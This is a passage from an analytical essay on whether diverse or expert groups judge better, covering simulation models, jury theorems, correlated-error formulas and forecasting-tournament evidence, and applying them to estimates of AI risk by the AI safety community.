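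This answers Thompson's objection. Random teams do well because they happen to cover many methods, and a team chosen deliberately to cover more does better. Romaniega doesn't contest the finding, but he objects that such replies concentrate on the simulation and leave the theorem as empty as before.

But coverage also makes the original result less impressive. Reijula and Kuorikoski found that nearly half of random teams of ten have all twelve step lengths, so these teams try every method in the model. No team working on an open scientific problem could do that, since nobody has a list of all the methods.

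### Tasks where skill carries over

Another weakness of the simulation is that its best solvers are not experts. The values on the ring are random, so a solver that does well on one ring has no advantage on the next, whereas a butcher who could judge the weight of Galton's ox could presumably judge other oxen too. Grim and colleagues suggest calling such solvers the luckiest rather than the best.

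They then built smoother rings so that skill could matter. They assigned random values to only some of the points and joined them with straight lines, so that the values formed slopes. The smoothing factor is the average number of steps between those points. A solver's score on one of these rings did help predict its score on another. Certain step lengths were useful almost everywhere. A step of 1 lets a solver climb any slope to the top, and a step of 12 gives it the best chance of crossing a valley. At a smoothing factor of 6, more than 99% of the top solvers had both step lengths.

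Above a smoothing factor of about 4, the team of the best solvers beat the random team, although the online supplement puts the crossover between 5 and 6. The lead was small but consistent (0.760 against 0.756 at a factor of 6). So random teams lost their advantage at roughly the point where high scores began to reflect skill.

The random team's advantage returned when there were more methods to choose from. At a smoothing factor of 8, the best solvers won if step lengths went up to 12, but the random team won if they went up to 24. As a rough rule, random teams did better once the longest available step was at least three times the smoothing factor. The top solvers rely on a few step lengths, which make up a smaller share of the available steps in a larger pool.

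The way a team works together also matters. Hong and Page had reported that it made no difference whether members took turns or all searched at once from the same point, with the team adopting the best result. Grim and colleagues found that searching at once gave random teams a strong advantage over a wide range of settings. Increasing team size also helped random teams.

The supplement's results for mixed teams may be the most useful ones for anyone putting together a real team. When all nine members searched at once, teams with three or four top solvers and the rest random did better than teams made up entirely of either. When members took turns on smooth rings, the best mixture was seven or eight top solvers with one or two random ones. These results support adding some outsiders to a group of specialists, a much milder proposal than replacing the specialists with randomly chosen people.

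Reijula and Kuorikoski changed the model in another way so that skill could matter. They added a staircase of rising values to the random ring, which a solver could climb only with the right combination of step lengths. When a few step lengths were enough, small teams of top solvers clearly beat random teams. When the staircase required many different step lengths and the teams were large, random teams had a slight advantage. It is plausible that a specialist is harder to beat on a problem that one person's skills can cover than on one that needs more skills than any one person has.

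Reijula and Kuorikoski also tested an earlier model by Hong and Page, in which a solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions and each solver can flip certain sets of them. They found no systematic difference between random teams and the best ones. Flipping the same set twice restores the original decisions, so a solver with four such sets can reach only 16 solutions. Reijula and Kuorikoski think cognitive diversity probably helps groups solve problems, but they conclude that Hong and Page's models are not reliable evidence of when it outweighs ability.

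Research outside these models doesn't consistently favour diversity either. The simulation study *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier work as finding that diversity matters more than ability when groups estimate a quantity, but that ability tends to matter more on difficult technical or mathematical problems. This is roughly the reverse of what a reader of Hong and Page would expect.

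### Yes-or-no questions with shared sources

None of this applies to yes-or-no questions, for which Duijf built his model of judges who share sources. In the model, each judge adopts the majority view among the few sources they consult, and the team then decides by majority vote.

Two of his examples have 18 sources and teams of three judges, each of whom consults three sources. In the first, four sources are right 60% of the time and the others 59%. A judge who uses only the better sources is right 64.8% of the time. Three such judges must share most of their sources, and their majority is also right 64.8% of the time, so the second and third judges add nothing. A more diverse team, whose judges use only the 59% sources and have none in common, is more accurate. Each of its judges is right 63.4% of the time, but their majority is right 69.6% of the time.

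In the second example, the four good sources are right 90% of the time and the others are right 50% of the time. The expert team is right 97.2% of the time. A diverse team that happens to use only the other sources is right 50% of the time, even if its members' judgments are independent.

Duijf then simulated teams of nine judges, each of whom had five of 13 or 17 sources. The expert team was the nine individually most accurate judges, and the diverse teams had as little overlap in their sources as possible. The diverse teams did better when the sources were right 70% or 75% of the time on average, and the experts did better when the average was 55% or 60%. At 65% the experts were slightly ahead in most versions. It made little difference whether the judges told each other only their verdicts or all their evidence, or whether they gave extra weight to evidence that several of them mentioned.

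All nine experts consulted the same two top sources, and any two of them disagreed at most a quarter of the time, so when they shared only their verdicts, their majority was at most 1.7 percentage points more accurate than their best member. They still beat the diverse judges if their individual lead was more than about eight points, and lost otherwise. When they pooled all their evidence and counted each piece once, they did as well as one person who consulted the nine best sources.

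Critics of the AI safety community could cite the 60% example, because it shows how little a second expert with the same reading list may add. The simulations give them less support, because Duijf's results favour the experts when most sources on a question are barely better than chance, which is a reasonable worry about catastrophes that have never happened. But Duijf's experts are the judges with the best sources, and he could identify them because he had set each source's reliability himself. Nobody has such reliability ratings for arguments about AI catastrophe, so an outsider can't tell whether the community resembles the expert team or nine people with the same mediocre sources.

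Duijf describes two other pieces of work that bear on such questions. Keuschnigg and Ganser's 2017 simulations point to the importance of individual ability in small groups that vote. In 2025, Hong and Page studied two-option questions with a model in which each person judges by a simplified picture of the problem. They worked out the range within which a majority's accuracy must fall, which depends partly on the group's diversity. This result is more modest than their 2004 one because it doesn't establish whether diverse groups or groups of able individuals do better.

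### Finding failures and estimating the risk

The search model fits some AI safety work quite well, such as looking for ways to make an AI system misbehave before it is released. A tester who finds one can demonstrate it to the others, and a failed suggestion wastes only some time. Testers who all learned the same few tricks will tend to miss the same failures, much as the nine top solvers on the ring had only five step lengths between them. Someone who has investigated industrial accidents or bank fraud might try something that no machine-learning researcher would think of. The results for mixed teams suggest adding such people to the specialists, provided they know enough to make useful attempts.

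The model fits the choice of a research direction less well. Its solvers all agree on the value of every solution, so they always recognise an improvement. Researchers often disagree about whether a proposal is progress or a distraction, and it may take years to find out. An unusual idea can still be useful, since a funder can try it on a small scale and drop it if it fails. But a community won't benefit from hearing a better idea if it can't recognise it as better, however diverse its members are.

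The model is of almost no use for estimating the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe. If one forecaster says 5% and another says 60%, no one can check whether moving from the first number to the second is an improvement, so the forecasters have no way to work towards the truth by taking turns. Search can change the estimate only indirectly, through discoveries such as a new way for safeguards to fail, which is a reason to raise it, or a better safeguard, which is a reason to lower it. A more varied community might make more discoveries of both kinds, but Hong and Page's result doesn't show which kind would change the estimate more.

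## How many independent judges a community with shared sources contains

Duijf's nine expert judges all relied on the same two top sources, and voting made them barely more accurate than their best member. A hundred AI safety researchers who learned the subject from the same books could also gain little from combining their judgments. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective number of judges, which is the number of fully independent judges who would be as informative as the actual, correlated ones.

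### Condorcet's theorem and common causes

Condorcet considered a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that the voters err independently. The majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100%. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. This is because the share of correct votes in a large group tends to be close to 60%, which is a majority.

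Voters who don't influence one another may still not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls assuming otherwise a "tempting mistake". A secret ballot stops one juror from swaying another, but both jurors heard the same witness. Anything that affects several votes at once is a common cause, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even a hot courtroom. Common causes usually make people err together. If one juror got the verdict wrong, it is more likely that the witness was lying, and so more likely that the next juror is wrong too.

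Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, work out what we must hold fixed for votes to be independent. Modern versions of Condorcet's jury theorem hold fixed only the truth, such as whether the defendant is guilty. Votes can still be correlated, because sunny weather might put the whole jury in a forgiving mood. If we also hold every common cause fixed, the jurors' votes are independent as long as the jurors don't influence one another.

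But then Condorcet's other assumption, that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, fails when the shared evidence is misleading. We can reasonably assume that doctors are usually right, but not when they are all relying on a pregnancy test that gave a false negative. In that case, asking more doctors makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Dietrich and Spiekermann divide problems into easy ones, on which each person is right with a probability p above 50%, and hard ones, on which misleading evidence lowers that probability to 1 − p. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of problems that are easy. Suppose p is 70% and four problems in five are easy. One person is then right 62% of the time and the majority in a group of 11 is right 75% of the time, but the majority's accuracy can't exceed 80% in a group of any size. If people who were right 62% of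 the time erred independently, the majority in a large enough group would almost never be wrong.

If hard problems outnumber easy ones, larger groups do worse than smaller ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann doubt that this could last, since a person who noticed she was usually wrong could reverse her opinions. But she would need feedback to notice, and forecasters of human extinction don't get any.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, examine the case closest to a community with a common reading list. Their jurors all see the same evidence, so the truth can affect the votes only through that evidence. Adding jurors helps the group interpret the evidence correctly, but doesn't help it detect whether the evidence is misleading.

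### The formula and its ceiling

Numerical estimates have a similar ceiling, and it is easy to calculate. Suppose J judges answer many questions, and that each judge's errors average out to zero over the questions, with a variance (average squared error) of σ². Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. The variance of the group's average estimate is then

σ² × (1 + (J − 1)r) / J

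With n independent judges, r is zero and the variance is σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

**n = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)**

This formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). As J grows, n approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Correlation between errors | 5 judges | 13 judges | 100 judges | Ceiling |
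|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 13 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Even a modest correlation is expensive. At 0.2, which many people would hardly call groupthink, a hundred judges are worth fewer than five.

In the notation x = T + b + e, r is the share of the error variance that comes from b, the shared error. If a hundred insiders' errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the shared part of the variance is 0.8 and the personal part is 0.2. Averaging their judgments reduces the personal part to 0.002 and leaves the shared part unchanged, so the variance of the average is 0.802. A second hundred insiders would lower it to 0.801.

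Adding one outsider who is as accurate as any single insider, and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, lowers the variance far more than adding the second hundred insiders did. The midpoint between the outsider's estimate and the insiders' average has a variance of (0.802 + 1)/4, or 0.45.

This works only if the outsider gets about half the weight. If the same person were weighted equally as the 101st member of the panel, the variance would fall only from 0.802 to 0.786. A survey that adds a few outsiders to many insiders and takes the mean therefore loses most of the information the outsiders add. The gain also shrinks if the outsider is less accurate than the insiders.

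### Correlated opinions and correlated errors

In a classic test of averaging, *Aggregating Subjective Forecasts*, Ashton and Ashton (1985) asked 13 executives, managers and salespeople at Time, Inc. magazines other than *Time* to forecast how many pages of advertising *Time* would sell in a year. Each person made 42 forecasts from the same five pieces of information, such as the number of pages advertisers had already booked. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the average correlation between the forecasters as 0.60. By the formula, the 13 forecasters are worth 1.6 independent judges.

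However, 0.60 is the correlation between their forecasts, and the formula needs the correlation between their errors, which can be very different. A hundred thermometers in one city will agree almost perfectly over a year, because they all rise in summer and fall in winter. If each has its own small, unrelated fault, their errors are independent and they count as a hundred separate measurements. Perfect judges would also agree perfectly, because they would all give the right answer.

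We can also estimate the correlation between the forecasters' errors, because the results for *Time* are known. Ashton and Ashton found that individual forecasts had an average error of 10.52%. Averaging the forecasts of two people reduced this to 8.89%, of five people to 7.69%, and of all 13 to 7.19%. If the 13 forecasters had been independent and unbiased, the error should have fallen to about 2.9%, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective number of judges. The actual improvement is what we would expect from about 2.1 independent judges, which implies an error correlation of about 0.42. The figures for two and five people imply nearly the same correlation, so the formula fits quite well. It also implies that averaging an unlimited number of such forecasts would still leave an error of nearly 7%.

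So the correlation between forecasts made the panel look somewhat more redundant than it was. The correlation between the thermometers' readings would be far more misleading.

Broomell and Budescu also give a formula for how much agreement to expect from accuracy alone. If two people's estimates each have a correlation of 0.7 with the truth, and the truth is all that connects them, their estimates will have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, with each other. A higher correlation means that they also tend to err in the same direction. In Broomell and Budescu's examples, agreement was never below this benchmark and was usually well above it. But the test requires knowing how closely each person's estimates follow the truth, which nobody knows for estimates of the risk from AI.

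Agreement among AI safety researchers is therefore ambiguous. A critic who points out that they all say the same thing has not yet shown anything about their errors.

### Where the correlation comes from

Broomell and Budescu model an expert as someone who takes several cues, such as a patient's test results, gives each a weight, adds them up and makes some random errors. Two experts can then agree because the cues carry much the same information or because the experts give them similar weights. Random errors reduce agreement.

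How closely experts agree usually depends most on the cues they use. Suppose two experts use the same eight cues, which have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, and each expert ranks the cues by importance and weights them accordingly. With a small amount of random error, the formula gives their judgments a correlation of 0.90 if they rank the cues identically and 0.87 if their rankings are unrelated. The rankings make much difference only when the cues are unrelated to one another, in which case the correlation falls from 0.90 with identical rankings to 0.71 with unrelated ones.

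Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 keen players of fantasy baseball, who judged the value of unnamed players from a few statistics. Agreement was highest, at 0.88, in the group whose statistics overlapped most, and lowest, at 0.61, in the group whose statistics overlapped least. The model had predicted 0.92 and 0.60.

If this carries over to AI risk, disagreement within the community about which consideration matters most is weak evidence that its members judge independently. One researcher may worry mostly about deceptive systems and another about the speed of progress, but they can still reach similar conclusions if they draw on overlapping arguments. However, the model assumes that everyone has all the cues. If two people relied on different, unrelated cues, their judgments would not be correlated.

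### Founding texts as a common cause

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays are the obvious candidates for a common cause of error in AI safety. A mistake in such a text could do more damage the more heavily its readers rely on it. Suppose each researcher's estimate is a weighted average of one founding text and some evidence that nobody else has, and that the two are equally reliable. If everyone gives the text a third of the weight, the correlation between their errors is 0.2, and the community can never be worth more than five independent judges, however large it is. At half the weight, the correlation is 0.5 and the ceiling is two judges. At two thirds, the correlation is 0.8 and the ceiling is 1.25.

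Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of 217 people provides some evidence about the real weights. Most respondents were involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the far future and includes much of AI safety. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the influences respondents credited most included several organisations and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. Books, blogs and other written work received 20–30% of the credit that respondents distributed among 34 listed influences.

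No single influence received more than 10% in Open Philanthropy's detailed results, which counts against the idea that the community follows one book. But the 34 influences are not all independent. Several respondents first met these ideas in a post on the blog Wait But Why, which was based on the work of Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Someone who had read only the blog and someone who had read only *Superintelligence* would name different influences but could share Bostrom's mistakes.

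A few people arrived by more than one route. Open Philanthropy counted 13 respondents who said they found two clusters of ideas separately, such as Bostrom's work and effective altruism, and noticed the connection only later. The true number is probably higher, since Open Philanthropy had not asked about it.

The survey is an imperfect guide to beliefs about AI. Respondents rated what had increased their positive impact on the world, and a grant or a job could do that as easily as an argument. Open Philanthropy also invited people whom it or its advisers considered promising, so the sample mostly leaves out people who read *Superintelligence* and were unconvinced.

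Reading a text is also different from believing it. A book that persuades half its readers and annoys the rest is a shared source that causes disagreement. Readers can correct a founding text, as Garfinkel did when he found the gap in the classic argument for a sudden catastrophe. The shared error is what remains after such corrections, and a list of what people have read doesn't show how much remains.

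### Two clusters of opinion among AI experts

Field's survey also provides some evidence of how opinions about AI are correlated. Most of the people Field contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about two thirds of those who replied were academics.

Their answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People in the first cluster tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the second tended to think that advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

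If people tend to hold such beliefs together, a person who agrees with the community on five points may have made one judgment rather than five. The same is true of the sceptics, and the effective number of independent judges is unknown for both groups. But Field's two worldviews may be two ends of one scale. He drew his clusters from correlations between statements, some as low as 0.25, and these don't show that the experts themselves fall into two camps.

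The link between familiarity with safety concepts and concern also appears in specific beliefs. Among respondents who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the others. The gap was smaller for instrumental convergence, where 29% of those who knew the concept better expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest.

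Field reports a correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated, so either one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. This is weaker than the strong link Field describes between unfamiliarity and lack of concern.

He also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short passages (three warnings about AI or other technology and one ordinary news article) and then rated the same statements again. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between passages were not statistically significant. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments, though the excerpts took only five minutes to read and only 87 people reached this stage.

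None of this measures shared error, because the survey recorded opinions on questions that have no known answers yet.

### What it would take to measure the number

Nobody has measured the effective number of judges in the AI safety community. Any figure for it is a guess, as are the correlations of 0.5 and 0.8 used above.

It is possible in principle to measure how closely safety researchers' errors correlate with each other's and with those of outsiders. A panel of researchers and a panel of outsiders would privately answer the same questions about AI before discussing them. The questions would need to resolve within a year or two, such as what score the best system will reach on a given test. Once the answers were known, subtracting them from the forecasts would give the errors, which could be compared within each panel and between the two. The correlation between the panels is the most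 useful figure, because it would show whether outsiders bring new information or make the same mistakes as the researchers.

Estimating how correlated the judges' errors are would take many questions. With only ten, an estimated correlation of 0.5 could easily be off by 0.2 or more. The questions would also have to be about different things. If they all depend on how fast AI improves, a panel that underestimates the pace will get every one wrong, and fifty questions will provide little more information than one. Recording what each person had read would let researchers check whether people with the same sources make the same mistakes.

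Even then, two researchers could make unrelated errors in predicting next year's test scores and still share a mistaken premise about whether a very capable system would act against its developers.

### Asking people to predict each other's answers

We can correct for shared information before the true answer is known, because people often know which of their evidence others also have.

Suppose a hundred researchers estimate when AI will reach some milestone. All of them have read the same published forecast of 2040. Each also has private evidence, which on average points to 2030, the correct date. Because the two seem equally reliable, each researcher sensibly gives them equal weight, and the average estimate is 2035. Averaging has cancelled the scatter in the private evidence, but the published forecast still has half the total weight, although it is only one of 101 sources.

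We can also ask the researchers to predict their colleagues' average estimate. A researcher whose own estimate is 2035 knows that the others have read the forecast of 2040, and her best guess is that their private evidence points to 2035, the same year as her own estimate. So she predicts the midpoint, 2037.5. The predictions are later than the estimates, which shows that the shared forecast has made the estimates later. We can then calculate both the shared forecast and the private evidence. Twice the average prediction minus the average estimate gives 2040, the shared forecast, and twice the average estimate minus 2040 gives 2030, the private evidence.

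Real people won't follow this arithmetic so neatly. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* presents a more robust method, which weights each person's estimate using their prediction of the others' estimates. This method outperformed existing ones in simulations and on data from several experiments.

In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy described a related technique for yes-or-no questions, which they named the "surprisingly popular" answer. Suppose we ask a crowd whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. On average, people put the probability at 65% but expect others to put it at 75%. "No" is more popular than they predicted, and it is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this also know that many others don't, so they expect to be outnumbered, while people who are guessing expect everyone else to guess as they do.

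Someone could try this technique on AI risk by asking each researcher for a probability of catastrophe and a prediction of their colleagues' average. But researchers publish their numbers and discuss them constantly, so many could recite the average from memory, and their predictions would then add no information. The technique also assumes that people who think they know something special usually do. A convinced pessimist and a convinced sceptic may both believe they have seen what everyone else has missed, and at least one of them is wrong.

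No such method can extract information that nobody has. If everyone on the panel had read only the same mistaken book, they would all give its answer and correctly predict that the others would too.

### AI forecasters as extra judges

AI systems now make forecasts too, so they might seem an easy source of judges from outside the community. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes programs that guide a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude through lengthy research. In July 2026 its author asked two of them whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, while a human superforecaster, meaning someone with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gave 5–10%. The two systems gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2% that the US and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, with checks on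 data centres.

The agreement is impressive, but like agreement among people, it could come from shared sources rather than independent judgment. Large language models learn from much the same public text, which probably includes the founding essays of AI safety and the replies to them. Two forecasting programs may even run on the same model. Asking one model a hundred times reduces the random variation in its answers but doesn't correct errors it learned in training, so it is much closer to consulting one more judge than a hundred.

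Forecasting programs could still be useful judges if their errors differ from those of human experts, and this is easier to check for machines than for people. One program took five minutes and cost $8 per forecast, so researchers could put hundreds of short-range questions to several programs and a human panel, then compare their errors once the outcomes were known. Astral Codex Ten notes that there is less evidence on how such programs handle long-term and truly strange events, and does not accept their low odds for the treaty.

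## When a similar but skilled team beats a diverse crowd

A panel equivalent to only two independent judges can still be more accurate than a more diverse panel if its members are skilled enough. The effective number of judges measures how much a group gains by averaging, but not how accurate its members are individually. The psychologist Robin Hogarth combined both factors in *A Note on Aggregating Opinions* (1978).

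### Trading skill against similarity

Hogarth measured accuracy by validity, which is the correlation between a person's estimates and the true values over many questions. A validity of 1 means that the estimates rise and fall exactly with the truth, and 0 means that they have nothing to do with it. Suppose J judges have an average validity of v, and the average correlation between their estimates is r. According to Hogarth's formula, which Broomell and Budescu reproduce, the validity of the group's average is

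**√J × v / √(1 + (J − 1)r)**

If we scale the truth and each person's estimates to a variance of 1, averaging the estimates leaves their covariance with the truth at v but shrinks their variance from 1 to (1 + (J − 1)r)/J. Dividing v by the square root of that variance gives the formula.

Here are three panels of ten:

| Panel | v | r | Validity of the average | Limit for a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
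| Skilled and similar | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Diverse, moderately skilled | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Diverse, less skilled | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The second, diverse panel beats the first even though its members are much worse individually. But if their validity falls from 0.4 to 0.37, the two panels are about equal, and at 0.3 the diverse panel is clearly worse. Adding members wouldn't close that gap, because even a million such people would only reach 0.67.

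The formula also supports adding an occasional outsider to a skilled team. Adding an eleventh specialist like the other ten hardly changes the first panel's validity, but adding someone with a validity of only 0.4, whose estimates correlate at 0.2 with everyone else's, raises it to 0.72. An outsider with that correlation would help as long as her own validity was above about 0.2.

An r of 0.7 is lower than the correlations Broomell and Budescu cite: 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. The 0.2 in the table is the doubtful number, and anyone who proposes a diverse panel of experts should expect their judgments to be more correlated than that.

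The formula also can't detect constant exaggeration, an error that critics of the AI safety community often suspect. A panel that put every risk at exactly twice its true size would have a validity of 1, because its estimates would still rise and fall with the truth.

### The Good Judgment Project

The best-known test of a skilled elite comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016), it drew more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions about world events. The Good Judgment Project, founded by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat the four other academic teams.

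*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the tournament's first two years, which covered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. The researchers scored forecasts with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question adds the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no". Someone who says 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% scores 0.5.

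In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 2,246 people to twelve conditions. The conditions differed in training and in whether people worked alone, saw other people's forecasts, belonged to a team or traded in a prediction market. They then took the five best performers from each condition and formed five teams of twelve, whose members they called superforecasters. The idea of grouping the best performers together came partly from schools, where strong pupils tend to learn faster among other strong pupils.

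If the sixty had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year. Instead they beat every other group by a wide margin:

| Second-year forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
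| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

A forecaster who puts 55% on the correct answer scores 0.40, and one who puts 65% on it scores 0.25. The superforecasters were therefore well ahead in the first week, before most of the news about a question had come in.

In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues report that superforecasters maintained their accuracy for a second year. The researchers attribute this to ability and thinking style, skills specific to forecasting, motivation, and the stimulating company of other superforecasters.

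These causes are hard to separate. The researchers did not leave a random half of the top performers in ordinary teams, so nobody knows how well those people would have done there. The superforecasters also worked much harder, revising their forecasts often and making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, they were also more likely to share news and question their teammates.

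The table also compares individual forecasters, while the argument about diversity concerns averaged forecasts. If a thousand ordinary forecasters score 0.40 each, the average of their forecasts could score much better. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project as a whole beat the simple average of the crowd, but attributes this to training, teams and markets, and better ways of combining forecasts, as well as to the elite teams. The tournament is strong evidence that forecasting skill exists and lasts, but weaker evidence that sixty similar people beat the average of a large, varied crowd.

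### Bias, information and noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) used data from the tournament to work out what the better forecasters did better. Their model extends an idea from Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar's *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. That paper treats everything that will decide an event as a pool of small pieces of evidence, some for it and some against. The event happens if the evidence for it outweighs the evidence against it. Each forecaster sees only part of the pool and forecasts from that part.

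In this picture, forecasters differ only in which parts of the information pool they use and how much of it. The 2021 model adds bias and noise. In that model, a forecaster is noisy if her probabilities respond to things unrelated to the outcome, such as a vivid headline or her mood that morning.

Each of these shows up differently in a forecaster's record. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. A forecaster whose average forecast is 40% has a bias towards yes. If she has good information, her forecasts are much higher for the 30 events that happened than for the 70 that didn't. If she is noisy, her forecasts vary a lot within each of those two groups, for reasons unrelated to the outcomes.

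Superforecasters used information better than other people did, but their largest advantage was that their forecasts were less noisy. Training and teamwork also improved accuracy largely by reducing noise. This surprised the researchers, since one might expect the best forecasters to succeed mainly by reading the news more shrewdly.

The finding implies that elite forecasters should have a smaller lead over a large crowd's average than over its typical member. Averaging cancels noise that differs from person to person, which gives the crowd much of the benefit that a superforecaster gets through discipline.

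### Picking a few people from a crowd

In the second half of 2005, Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of roughly fifty economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey. Over the next six months, he ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, an early draft of their research, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) use his case to argue against relying on the single best forecaster. They suggest ranking people by past accuracy and averaging the forecasts of the top few.

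They tested this on 31,700 estimates of things like temperatures and prices from laboratory studies, and on about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. The table gives each method's error as a percentage of the average member's error, with people ranked on their whole record so far:

| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best person so far | 75% | 90% |
| Average of everyone | 63% | 79% |
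| Average of a top group of two to ten | 58% | 76% |

Most of the benefit comes from averaging itself. The small groups' lead over the whole crowd could be due to chance in both columns, but it was clearer for economists ranked on their latest results alone (74% against 79%). In another experiment, 80 students could earn money by choosing which of 11 economists to follow. Only 16 did better than they would have by averaging all 11 every time.

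The published version, *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), covers 90 data sets and recommends groups of about five. In *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, Soll says that the ten economists with the best record over the previous five quarters beat the whole panel, and that adding more economists made the average worse.

A much larger test used fantasy football, in which players pick teams of real footballers and score points based on how those footballers perform. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri followed 61,635 players through the 2012/13 season of the English game. Each week a player names a captain, whose points count double. The researchers ranked players by experience and results in earlier seasons, then calculated how many captain points groups of different sizes would have earned over the season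 by using their most popular choice each week.

Copying a random player's captains would have earned 212 points, and following the majority of all 61,635 players would have earned about 280. Every group of up to 10,000 top-ranked players earned more than 300. Combining their choices still helped, because 93% of the top 10,000 failed to reach 300 on their own.

Goldstein and colleagues explain the result with a simple model in which voters choose between two options and err independently. The best voter is right 80% of the time, and each further voter is a little less accurate, though always better than a coin toss. The majority is most accurate with 61 voters. With thousands, it becomes less accurate than the best voter alone, because every vote counts the same and the many voters who are barely better than chance can outvote the few who know more.

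Another way to deal with this is to weight people differently. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) measure each person's contribution, which is how much including that person raised or lowered the score of the crowd's average on past questions. They drop everyone with a negative contribution and weight the rest in proportion to theirs. People earn a high contribution by being right when most of the crowd is wrong.

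A test of contribution weighting used 104 current-affairs questions and 420 volunteers who had each answered at least ten. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 75, the plain average scored 83.7 and the contribution-weighted average 88.3. Weighting people by their own past scores gave 77.4, worse than the plain average. On 90 new questions, the contribution method beat the plain average 71 times, though it did worse than the plain average on questions about the economy.

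These weights increase with useful disagreement as well as skill. When Budescu and Chen applied the method to forecasts of European inflation, they found 15 economists who improved the group's average despite scoring worse than someone who considered every outcome equally likely. Their forecasts helped much as the guess of 2020 helped the panel whose other members had all guessed too late.

Budescu, Lakshmikanth and colleagues (2016) later found that the method works better when people have gained skill from training or from working in teams. Similarly, the economist Robin Hanson, who worked with one of the Good Judgment Project's rivals, wrote in *Wanted: Elite Crowds* that most of the value in his team's system came from a few dozen of its thousands of participants.

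### How alike are superforecasters?

None of these studies selected people for being alike. As far as anyone knows, the top 10,000 fantasy football players had only their good records in common. Superforecasters can't be used as proof that like-minded groups do well unless someone shows that they are like-minded.

Superforecasters come from a fairly narrow population. Mellers and colleagues recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and required a university degree. Of the people who qualified, 83% were men, 76% were US citizens and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. The better forecasters also scored higher on tests of intelligence and open-mindedness. But they had studied many different subjects, and the sixty superforecasters came in equal numbers from conditions that differed in training and ways of working.

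The researchers deliberately made the teams uniform in ability. Similar ability can make forecasters agree without making their errors correlated, but Mellers and colleagues don't report how strongly the superforecasters' errors were correlated.

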